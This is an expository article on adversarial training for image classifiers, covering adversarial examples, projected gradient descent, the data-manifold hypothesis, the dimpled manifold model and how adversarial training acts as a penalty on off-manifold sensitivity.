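# Adversarial training as regularisation toward the geometry of the data

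## What is adversarial training, and what does it mean to fit a model to the geometry of the data?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. Researchers have applied it mostly to neural networks that classify images. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters until the network assigns the right labels to a set of examples. Before each adjustment, adversarial training also alters the examples slightly, in whatever way most increases the network's error, and keeps the original labels. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej and Cloninger, 2026) describes it as a common technique, more than a decade after the first experiments.

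It is less clear why adversarial training works. One explanation is based on the geometry of the data. Real photographs occupy a very thin region of the space of all possible images, and a network can classify them all correctly while still reacting strongly to changes that lead out of that region. On this explanation, adversarial training suppresses those reactions, so the network responds mainly to changes within the region and in that sense fits the geometry of the data.

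### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched such spaces for the smallest change that would alter a network's classification. They found a change that was hard to see for every network and sample they tried, and called the altered images "adversarial examples". Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them still got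 the right label.

An adversarial example must keep its true class. If someone redraws a handwritten 5 until it really is a 6, a network that classifies it as a 6 is correct. For alterations that stay within the range of real data, the definition in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) requires the original class to remain the most probable one under the true distribution. Nobody knows that distribution for photographs, so in practice researchers limit the size of the alteration and assume that the true class stays the same.

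The cap is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the size of a change. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) motivated the ℓ∞ norm in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by arguing that a classifier should not respond to differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, because an 8-bit image discards them. The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is now 8/255 in ℓ∞, which Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) use in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. It allows all 3,072 numbers in an image to change by up to 8/255 at once, for a maximum ℓ2 length of about 1.74.

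The choice of norm matters for any geometric argument. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, prove that in general no single decision boundary (the surface where a classifier's answer changes) is the most robust under every norm.

### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. Let θ stand for the network's parameters, x for an input, y for its label, and L for the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Ordinary training minimises the average of L(θ, x, y). Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget:

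min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. If training brought the objective close to zero, almost no perturbation within the budget would fool the network, whatever algorithm an attacker used. But nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network.

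Goodfellow and colleagues had approximated it with a single step, x + ε·sign(∇ₓL). The symbol ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the sign function keeps only whether each of its entries is positive or negative. For a linear model this "fast gradient sign method" finds the true worst case. For deep networks it can fall well short, and Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on its output at large budgets had no resistance to a stronger attack. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps:

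1. Start at a random point inside the ball of radius ε around x.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move a short distance α in the direction that raises the loss. Under an ℓ∞ budget, add α to each coordinate with a positive gradient and subtract α from each with a negative one.
4. If the point has left the ball, project it back. Under ℓ∞, clip each coordinate to within ε of its original value.
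5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

For CIFAR-10 they took seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The parameter update then lowers the loss at the final point, as if that point were the training example. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, guarantees that this update also lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

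Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD gets close to the highest loss that gradient-based search can find. They acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss may still exist.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because someone may find a stronger attack. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of 2017 had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, but its accuracy under attack was 56.1% against the one-step method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8%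 against twenty. Researchers now commonly measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of strong attacks that the public leaderboard RobustBench also uses for its scores.

Ordinary training does not make a network robust by this measure. A standard CIFAR-10 network examined by Salvatore and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. We cannot tell from a high robust accuracy what has changed inside a network. Ismalej and Cloninger trained small networks on MNIST under three adversarial objectives and found that ranking the defences by robust accuracy can give the opposite order to ranking them by the stability of the networks' internal representations.

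### The data manifold

A manifold is a smooth surface with any number of dimensions. A curved sheet of paper in a three-dimensional room, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold, because two numbers are enough to locate any point on it. The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that real data lie on or near a manifold. A handwritten digit can vary in slant, thickness and proportion, but changing its pixels independently usually produces something that nobody would write. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model each class as its own manifold and call the union of these the data manifold.

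The intrinsic dimension of the data, k, is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. The codimension is d − k, where d is the dimension of the input space. Salvatore and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of each CIFAR-10 class at about 10 using a method based on how evenly the variance is spread across directions. A second method, based on the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours, gave about 20, but it underestimates the dimension unless the sample is extremely large. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the vast majority of the 3,072 directions in the input space would lead off the manifold.

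*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) defines the split between on-manifold and off-manifold directions precisely. At each point x on the manifold, the tangent space is the flat k-dimensional space that just touches the manifold. A matrix P projects any vector onto the tangent space, and I − P gives the remainder, which is at right angles to the manifold. Every small perturbation u is therefore the sum of an on-manifold part, Pu, and an off-manifold part, (I − P)u. In an image of a 5, slanting the digit a little more is close to a pure on-manifold change, while lighting up a pixel in the blank corner is an off-manifold change. Because the manifold curves, the split is reliable only for small changes. For photographs, researchers have to estimate the tangent space, usually with a second network that compresses and reconstructs images.

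The same matrix splits the input gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each input coordinate, into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. A model has off-manifold robustness if its output changes less under off-manifold noise than under on-manifold noise. It has gradient alignment to the extent that its input gradient lies in the tangent space. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two properties are equivalent in the limit of very small Gaussian noise.

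All data are assumed to lie on the manifold, so they don't determine the correct answer for points off it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell adopt the convention that every point within ε of a class manifold belongs to that class. These points form a tube around the manifold, and the tube has the full d dimensions even when the manifold has very few. A robust classifier has to be right throughout the tube, although its clean training examples all come from the manifold in the middle.

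### Regularisation, and manifold regularisation in particular

Many functions fit the same training data. Regularisation steers training towards some of them by adding a penalty to the loss. Weight decay, for example, penalises large parameters. Geometric regularisation, in a broad sense, is any penalty on the shape of the learned function or its decision boundary, whether or not the penalty involves the data manifold.

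Manifold regularisation is older than the study of adversarial examples in deep networks, and narrower. Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani (2006), in *Manifold Regularization*, wanted to learn from data of which only a few examples had labels. They assumed that the right label changes slowly as one moves along the manifold, and chose the function f that minimises

average loss + γ_A ‖f‖² + γ_I ∫ ‖∇_M f(x)‖² dP(x)

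The first penalty measures the complexity of f over the whole input space. The second, which defines the method, averages the squared length of ∇_M f over the data distribution P, where ∇_M f is the gradient of f along the manifold. The constants γ_A and γ_I set the strengths of the first and second penalties. Since the manifold is unknown, Belkin and colleagues estimate the second penalty by linking nearby examples in a graph and penalising differences in f between linked examples, which requires no labels.

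Manifold regularisation discourages variation *along* the manifold, while the geometric account of adversarial training concerns variation at right angles to it. The literature has not always distinguished the two. Lee, Choi and Yoon (2015), in *Manifold Regularized Deep Neural Networks Using Adversarial Examples*, trained "manifold regularized" networks with a penalty on the distance between the last hidden layer's response to an image and its response to an adversarially altered copy. This penalty differs from Belkin's integral and does not confine the alteration to the manifold.

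### An example with two data points

Take two data points in the plane, (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1, and let the horizontal axis be the data manifold. A linear classifier with weights w predicts the label from the sign of w·x. Both w = (1, 0) and w = (1, 3) classify the two points correctly.

| | w = (1, 0) | w = (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Score w·x at the point (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 distance from each data point to the boundary | 1 | 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 |
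| Lowest score near (1, 0) within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| Sensitivity along the manifold | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity off the manifold | 0 | 3 |
| Share of the squared gradient that is off-manifold | 0 | 0.9 |
| Belkin's penalty along the manifold | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty on the whole weight vector, ‖w‖² | 1 | 10 |

An attack with a budget of 0.5 fools only the second classifier, w = (1, 3). The worst perturbation moves the point (1, 0) to about (0.84, −0.47), three times as far down as left, and the score turns negative. Against w = (1, 0), the best attack moves the point only to (0.5, 0), which is still classified correctly. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that adversarial examples arise where a class boundary cuts through the data manifold while lying close to it. The boundary of w = (1, 3) is an example,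 since it meets the axis at an angle of only about 18 degrees.

Ordinary training doesn't favour either classifier, because the second coordinate of both data points is zero and so the second weight never affects the loss. Belkin's manifold penalty doesn't distinguish the classifiers either, because both vary at the same rate along the first axis. A penalty on the whole weight vector does distinguish them, even though it contains no information about where the manifold lies.

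In this example, the attack budget must be less than 1. With a budget of 1, an attack can move either data point to the origin, which is equally far from both classes, so we can no longer assume that the point keeps its true label.

### Five claims in one thesis

The thesis that adversarial training regularises a network towards the geometry of its data is a chain of five claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

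1. *Adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty.* Goodfellow and colleagues already described it as a regulariser, while noting that its effect, unlike that of weight decay, can fade once a model classifies with enough confidence. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, build on an exact equivalence for two-class classifiers that may take any shape whatever. A deep network at the usual budgets might still obey no simple penalty.

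2. *The penalty acts mostly on off-manifold sensitivity.* This needs an argument, since the budget is the same in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues offer one: the output has to change along the manifold in order to tell the classes apart, so the ordinary loss resists any flattening there, and it offers no such resistance off the manifold. They present this as a heuristic and say that they have no rigorous theory. The claim fails if the penalty flattens the function about equally in both kinds of direction.

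3. *The trained model therefore matches the geometry of the data.* Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, put forward a version of this as a conjecture: adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along directions in which the data barely vary, and so confines the gradients to the image manifold. But a reduction in off-manifold sensitivity may stop far short of a match. If CIFAR-10 classes have about 20 dimensions, off-manifold directions outnumber on-manifold ones by roughly 150 to 1, and a little sensitivity left in each could add up to a great deal.

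4. *This match is what makes the model robust.* In the two-point example it is true by construction, because the classifiers differ in nothing else. Adversarial training changes many things about a deep network at once, including the overall size of its gradients, and alignment with the manifold could be a by-product. A correlation between alignment and robust accuracy cannot settle the matter. Imposing the geometry by some other route, and then attacking the network, comes closer to a test.

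5. *The loss of clean accuracy follows from the same mechanism.* Adversarially trained networks tend to do worse on unaltered inputs, and the two-point example gives no hint of why, since straightening the boundary there costs nothing. A penalty that acted only off the manifold would leave clean accuracy alone. A geometric account of the cost therefore needs the penalty to spill over onto the manifold and flatten the differences between classes. Srinivas and colleagues did see accuracy drop steeply at the point where on-manifold sensitivity began to fall. Morris and colleagues give a reason to look elsewhere as well. They compare the robust classifier with the Bayes classifier, the one with the lowest possible error on the true distribution, and prove that under mild conditions the gap between the two boundaries is at most of order √ε, or of order ε where the Bayes boundary is smooth. Their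 bound concerns the position of the boundary for classifiers of unlimited flexibility, so part of the cost in practice may come from the limits of real networks and real training sets.

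## Do adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, and why does ordinary training allow them?

The geometric account depends on the assumption that ordinary networks are highly sensitive to changes that lead off the data manifold. If most adversarial examples lay on the manifold instead, removing this sensitivity would do little for robustness. Experiments on images mostly support the assumption, but it is easy to read too much into them because nearly every direction in image space leads off the manifold.

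### How far adversarial examples lie from the manifold

Measuring how far an adversarial example lies from the manifold requires knowing where the manifold is, so Stutz and colleagues built a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold they knew. A program generates each 28×28-pixel image by taking a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 typefaces and shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating it by random amounts. They trained ordinary networks on these images and attacked the networks using PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1), stopping each attack as soon as the predicted label changed. For each of 4,377 adversarial examples, they searched for the closest image that the program could produce with the same letter and typeface.

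The image on the manifold closest to an adversarial example was almost always the original test image. If the perturbation had a large component along the manifold, some other image on the manifold would be closer, and the distance from the adversarial example to the manifold would be shorter than the perturbation. That distance was nearly equal to the perturbation's length, so the perturbations were almost perpendicular to the manifold.

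Real handwriting is not generated by a program, so its manifold has to be approximated. For EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits in the style of MNIST, Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold around each test image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours. The distance of the adversarial examples from this space again matched the length of the perturbation.

The right angle is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any low-dimensional surface. If the surface has k dimensions and the space has n, a random vector has on average only k/n of its squared length along the surface. With 50 dimensions out of 784 that is 6.4%, so random noise would also move a point away from the surface by about 97% of the noise's length. The EMNIST measurement therefore shows that attacks do not work mainly along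 the manifold, but not that they favour off-manifold directions.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, compared adversarial perturbations with random vectors. They trained autoencoders, which compress an image to k numbers and then reconstruct it, and estimated the manifold's tangent space from how the reconstruction changes as each number varies. They then divided the length of each ℓ2 adversarial perturbation by the length of its on-manifold part. For a random vector in n dimensions this ratio is about √(n/k), and a higher ratio would indicate that adversarial perturbations point off the manifold more than random vectors do.

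| Dataset | Input dimensions (n) | Estimated manifold dimensions (k) | Ratio for a random vector | Ratio for adversarial perturbations | Share of the change in scores due to the on-manifold part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7.00 | 3.68 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 4% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.48 | 5.50 | 2% |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which the perturbations pointed off the manifold more than chance would predict. On MNIST, their on-manifold part was nearly twice as long as that of a random vector. Shamir and colleagues suggest this may be because a linear classifier already does well on MNIST.

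They put more weight on two other results. The on-manifold part had little effect on the classification, and attacks confined to the manifold had to travel 3.6 to 6.2 times as far as unrestricted ones, while those confined to off-manifold directions had to travel only 1 to 3% further. But counting dimensions predicts most of this. If the score is close to linear near an image, an attack confined to the manifold has to go further by roughly the ratio in the fifth column, and a gradient pointing in a random direction would give factors of 4.9 to 7. Ordinary networks are vulnerable off the manifold largely because almost all directions are off the manifold. This is enough for the geometric account, which requires off-manifold sensitivity to be large in total but doesn't require it to be unusually large in each direction.

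The estimates of the manifold are also crude. The CIFAR-10 reconstructions were on average 7.88 away from their originals in ℓ2 distance, while the adversarial examples were only about 0.3 away. The tangent space was therefore taken at a point more than twenty times as far from the image as the adversarial example was. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) criticises the off-manifold hypothesis partly because it is hard to decide whether a point is on the manifold, and partly because defences built on the hypothesis have a poor record.

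In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) approximated on-manifold attacks by two methods and found that these succeeded more often than off-manifold attacks. Stutz and colleagues, by contrast, had found on-manifold examples significantly harder to obtain. Such success rates depend on how one matches the limits on perturbation size for the two kinds of attack, since a modest change to a generative model's latent code can alter many pixels. I therefore would not read the disagreement as a refutation of either side's measurements.

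### Errors on the manifold itself

A cleaner challenge comes from a dataset whose manifold has an exact formula. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also cited as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They attacked the networks with PGD, modified only to rescale the point to its original length after each step, which kept it on its own sphere and in its own class.

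A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million fresh ones. The attack still found errors on the spheres themselves, so these adversarial examples lie on the data manifold. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that no choice of model avoids this. Suppose that a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right. The errors are furthest from everything else, on average, when they form a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. But in n dimensions any one coordinate of a random point varies by only about 1/√n, so nearly all of the sphere lies close to the equator, and even a small cap has to extend almost that far. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore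 at most of order

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this comes to about 0.10. Networks of three very different designs came close to the limit.

How much this matters for photographs depends on the dimension of the data manifold. These spheres have 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, so each point has only one off-manifold direction, whereas CIFAR-10 classes have perhaps 20 dimensions out of 3,072. In 20 dimensions, the same formula gives a distance of about 0.52 for a 1% error rate, and when Gilmer and colleagues trained networks on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors. They also showed that the limit does not carry over to MNIST, by constructing a set of errors that covers 1% of the data at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had an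 average distance of only 1.3, so something other than concentration keeps errors close to the data in real networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that bounds of this type probably do not explain practical adversarial examples by themselves.

One of the sphere experiments bears on ordinary training more generally. Gilmer and colleagues used a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, which let them check for errors exactly. They started it from a perfect solution and trained it further on a million examples. This lowered the average loss but distorted the boundary, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. The average loss falls as the network becomes more confident on typical points, so it can keep falling while the worst case gets worse.

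### Why off-manifold weights keep their starting values

Ordinary training constrains the weights even less in directions where the data do not vary. In the two-point example, the second weight never affects the loss, so if it starts at 3, it stays at 3.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the same thing happens in a simple neural network. Their network has m hidden neurons:

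N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(wᵢ·x, 0)

The sign of N(x) is the predicted class. Training adjusts the vectors wᵢ and leaves each output weight uᵢ fixed at +1/√m or −1/√m. The data lie in a flat subspace of codimension ℓ in a d-dimensional space.

For a training example x, the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is a multiple of x if the neuron is active (wᵢ·x > 0), and zero otherwise. Every update therefore lies in the data subspace, so the off-manifold part of wᵢ, which is at right angles to that subspace, keeps its random initial value. This part does not affect training either, because it contributes nothing to wᵢ·x.

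The size of the off-manifold gradient follows from this. At a point x₀ in the subspace, it is the sum of the off-manifold parts of the active neurons' weights, each multiplied by its uᵢ. Under the standard initialisation every coordinate of wᵢ has variance 1/d. With a active neurons, each of the ℓ off-manifold coordinates of the sum has variance a/(md), and the squared length is about aℓ/(md). Melamed and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16),

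‖off-manifold gradient at x₀‖ ≥ √(aℓ / 2md)

If half of the neurons are active and nearly all directions are off-manifold, the bound is about 0.5, regardless of the size of the network or the input. The length of an input grows like √d. The score N(x₀) at the least confidently classified training points stays small, because the loss gradient shrinks exponentially as the score rises. A small step off the subspace should therefore be enough to cancel the score.

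A large gradient doesn't guarantee that a small perturbation changes the predicted class, because the function may bend before the score changes sign. A second theorem shows that, with high probability, a perturbation along a single off-manifold direction, the same for every input, does change the class, and that its length is at most a constant multiple of N(x₀). But the proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images allows at most eight hidden neurons. The constant is also large. If a quarter of the neurons are active and push against the current label, the bound on the perturbation's length is about 45 times the score, while an image with coordinates of size 1 has a length of about 55. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition on ℓ as a limitation of their technique. I think the first theorem, which has no such condition, is the better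 guide to the mechanism.

The mechanism suggests two remedies that don't involve an attack. One is to start with smaller weights, which shrinks the off-manifold gradient in proportion. The other is weight decay, which multiplies the untrained parts of the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the penalty strength. Melamed and colleagues tested the first remedy on a three-layer network, using MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. With smaller starting weights in the first layer, unrestricted and off-manifold attacks had to move an image further to succeed, but there was almost no effect on attacks within the subspace.

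Ordinary training often includes weight decay, but usually too little to matter here. Shamir and colleagues trained their MNIST classifier with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001 for 40 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 200, or about 12,000 steps. By the formula, decay would have removed only about 1% of an untrained weight.

Whether the result extends to curved manifolds remains an open problem. The off-manifold directions are the same everywhere on a flat subspace, but on a curved manifold, a direction that leads off the manifold at one image may run along it at another. Training on the second image will then adjust weights that matter for the first.

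### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues proposed a broader picture of the same weakness, covering the position of the whole decision boundary. They simulated data lying on a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with patches of red and blue points arranged like a chessboard. After training, the boundary lay almost flat against the sheet, with shallow dimples that took it below the red patches and above the blue ones, rather than forming the vertical walls between patches that one might expect. An adversarial example is then a point slightly above or below the sheet, on the far side of the boundary.

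In their account the boundary reaches this shape in two phases:

1. **Clinging.** The initial boundary runs at random. Where it passes above a region of the sheet that holds both classes, one class is on the wrong side. Training pulls the boundary down towards those points, and nothing pushes it away again. Below the sheet the same thing happens in reverse, so the boundary soon lies close to the data everywhere.
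2. **Dimpling.** Training then bends the boundary slightly around each cluster to put it on the correct side. If the score changes steeply at right angles to the sheet, very shallow bends are enough.

The model explains why a picture of a cat does not look green after it is adversarially perturbed to be classified as guacamole. The perturbation moves towards the decision boundary perpendicular to the direction in which pictures of guacamole lie. The model also accommodates the tilted boundaries that Tanay and Griffin described for linear classifiers, which appear in a close view of the region between two neighbouring points.

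Both phases are visible in low-dimensional simulations with a line of data in a plane and a sheet of data in a cube. The evidence from real images is thinner. The boundary can't be plotted in 3,072 dimensions, so Shamir and colleagues tracked the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary while a deep network trained. The distance dropped quickly in the first few epochs, then fluctuated without a clear trend. The drop is consistent with the boundary clinging to the data, although the distance was already small before training began. The lack of a trend afterward is harder to interpret, because we might expect deepening dimples to increase the distance.

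Yannic Kilcher, who reviews machine-learning papers on video, disagreed with the model soon after it appeared, in a June 2021 review that Let's Play Index lists with a link to his replication code. The comparison with random vectors raises a more specific problem. Shamir and colleagues base the model on two claims, one of which is that training *develops* large gradients perpendicular to the manifold. If so, adversarial perturbations should be more perpendicular to it than random ones, but they were less perpendicular on two of the three datasets.

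A later theorem by Melamed and colleagues suggests a more modest reading. Near an image x, the boundary lies at a distance of roughly |f(x)|/s, where f(x) is the score and s is the slope of the score off the manifold. If s is left over from the initialisation and the scores on the data are moderate, the boundary has to pass close to every image, even if training doesn't build up any slope. On this reading, the boundary does have the dimpled shape, but the account of how it arises goes beyond the evidence.

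### When the classes overlap along the manifold

Real images do not lie exactly in a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues calculated that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10 and 216 for 95%. The rest is spread thinly over the remaining directions, so the weights along them receive some signal, which may even be useful.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2026) calls features with high variance "on-manifold" and features with low variance "off-manifold", whether or not the latter help to tell the classes apart. An earlier draft, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024), gives the example of birds and insects. Wing length varies a great deal and separates most of them, but the largest insects have longer wings than the smallest hummingbirds. The presence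 of a beak varies much less and separates the rest. A classifier that uses only wing length gets most animals right, but its boundary runs through the region where the two classes overlap, so the best classifier also needs the beak.

Gradient descent learns about the beak slowly. Let σ_on and σ_off be the spread of the data in the two kinds of direction. The curvature of the loss in a direction is roughly proportional to the squared spread there. To avoid overshooting in the steepest direction, the step size has to be no larger than about 1/σ_on². In an off-manifold direction each step then removes only a fraction σ_off²/σ_on² of the remaining error. For logistic regression and a two-layer linear network, Haldar and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed to come within δ of the best weights grows as

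- log(1/δ) for on-manifold weights,
- (σ_on/σ_off)² · log(1/δ) for off-manifold weights.

A spread ten times smaller means about a hundred times as many steps. Mathematicians call a problem with such unequal curvatures ill-conditioned.

This is hard to see from the loss, which falls quickly to a threshold that depends on how much the classes overlap along the manifold, and slowly after that. If the overlap is small, the threshold is close to zero, so training looks finished while the boundary is still in the wrong place. If the classes don't overlap, the on-manifold features are enough to separate them, and the theory predicts fast convergence to a robust classifier.

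Two remedies follow: train for much longer, or use a second-order method, which adapts the step to the curvature in each direction. Haldar and colleagues tried both on convolutional networks without any adversarial training. The 2024 draft reports robust accuracy under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget:

- On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, a network reached about 80% after 1,000 epochs with KFAC, an approximate second-order method. Mądry and colleagues had reported 3.5% for ordinary training.
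- On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the same method reached about 40% at the same budget.
- On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, a network reached about 60% after 4,000 epochs with Adam, a standard first-order optimiser. Limited hardware ruled out a run with KFAC.

In the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST runs, the training loss was close to zero after about ten epochs. As the theory predicts, robust accuracy kept rising long afterwards, and it rose faster with KFAC than without it.

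I would be cautious about these figures. The CIFAR-10 result is higher than the 47.04% that the draft quotes for a network with adversarial training, which would be very surprising for a network trained without adversarial examples. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, and when a network becomes extremely confident, the loss and its gradient can round to zero, which leaves the attack with nothing to follow. Longer training raises confidence, so this failure would produce much the same rising curve as a real gain in robustness. The draft's figures come from PGD alone, and an attack on the raw scores, or AutoAttack, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

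The gains from longer training disappeared when the networks included batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using the average and spread of each batch of examples. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to the different decision boundaries that the networks approach during training. Ordinary ReLU networks tend towards the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training points. Networks with batch normalisation tend towards a boundary that gives all training points a similar margin, which protects them less. Batch normalisation is a default in many image classifiers, so longer training would help those networks little even if the gains in other networks are real.

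The explanations by Melamed and by Haldar differ on the role of off-manifold weights. In Melamed's explanation, these weights are leftover noise, and a robust network has smaller ones. In Haldar's, some of them carry information that the network has not yet learned, and a robust network may need larger ones. A defence that suppressed all sensitivity to low-variance features would help if Melamed's explanation is right, but could do harm if Haldar's is.

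Adversarial training could help in both cases, because it moves the training examples off the manifold. Haldar and colleagues point out that this spreads the data in off-manifold directions, so gradient descent learns the weights in those directions faster, as long as the budget is smaller than the gap between the classes. In the two-point example, the attack on w = (1, 3) gives the point (1, 0) a negative second coordinate, so the next update reduces the leftover second weight.

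## What penalty does adversarial training add to the loss?

An ordinary penalty on the weights would also reduce the leftover second weight. For a linear model, the attack is exactly equivalent to a penalty on the size of the weights. For deep networks at the usual attack budgets, penalties on the gradient of the loss, the network's Jacobian matrix and the curvature of the loss only approximate the attack's effect. Researchers have tested these approximations by training with the penalty instead of the attack and measuring the resulting robustness.

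### The first-order penalty

Within a small enough budget, the loss is close to linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓL · δ

The worst case is then the largest value that ∇ₓL · δ can take when ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. That value is ε‖∇ₓL‖\*, where the star marks the dual norm. By definition, the dual norm of a vector g is the largest value of g · v over all vectors v of length at most 1. So

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖\*

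The ℓ2 norm is its own dual because the best attack of a given ℓ2 length points along the gradient. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best attack moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The effects add up to ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues use this result to connect several older methods. If training averages the loss on clean and attacked inputs, the penalty has weight ε/2. With an ℓ2 budget, this penalty becomes "double backpropagation", which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data rather than to defend against attacks.

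The same calculation shows why random noise does much less damage than an attack. Suppose all 3,072 entries of the gradient for a CIFAR-10 image have the same size g. An ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by 3,072εg. Moving each coordinate up or down by ε at random typically changes the loss by √3,072 · εg, about 55 times less, and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also prove that, at the start of training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows like √d in almost all standard architectures, where d is the number of input coordinates. This agrees with the theorem of Melamed and colleagues, in which the off-manifold gradient has an ℓ2 length of about 0.5 at any input size, because a vector of fixed ℓ2 length spread evenly over d coordinates has an ℓ1 norm proportional to √d.

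### Linear models, where the penalty is exact

For a linear classifier with label y = ±1, the quantity y w·x is the margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct. A perturbation within the budget can lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖\*. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove that the following replacements are exact:

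- In classification, the margin y w·x becomes y w·x − ε‖w‖\*.
- In regression, the squared error (y − w·x)² becomes (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖\*)².

In the two-point example both data points have the margin w₁, so with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 the worst-case margin is w₁ − 0.5‖w‖. As before, this is −0.58 for w = (1, 3) and 0.5 for w = (1, 0). Reducing the second weight from 3 to 0 therefore raises the worst-case margin by more than 1 and leaves the clean margin unchanged. Reducing the first weight from 1 to 0.5, with the second at 0, halves both margins. The penalty ‖w‖ is symmetric in the two weights, so this difference comes from the data, where the clean margin depends only on w₁.

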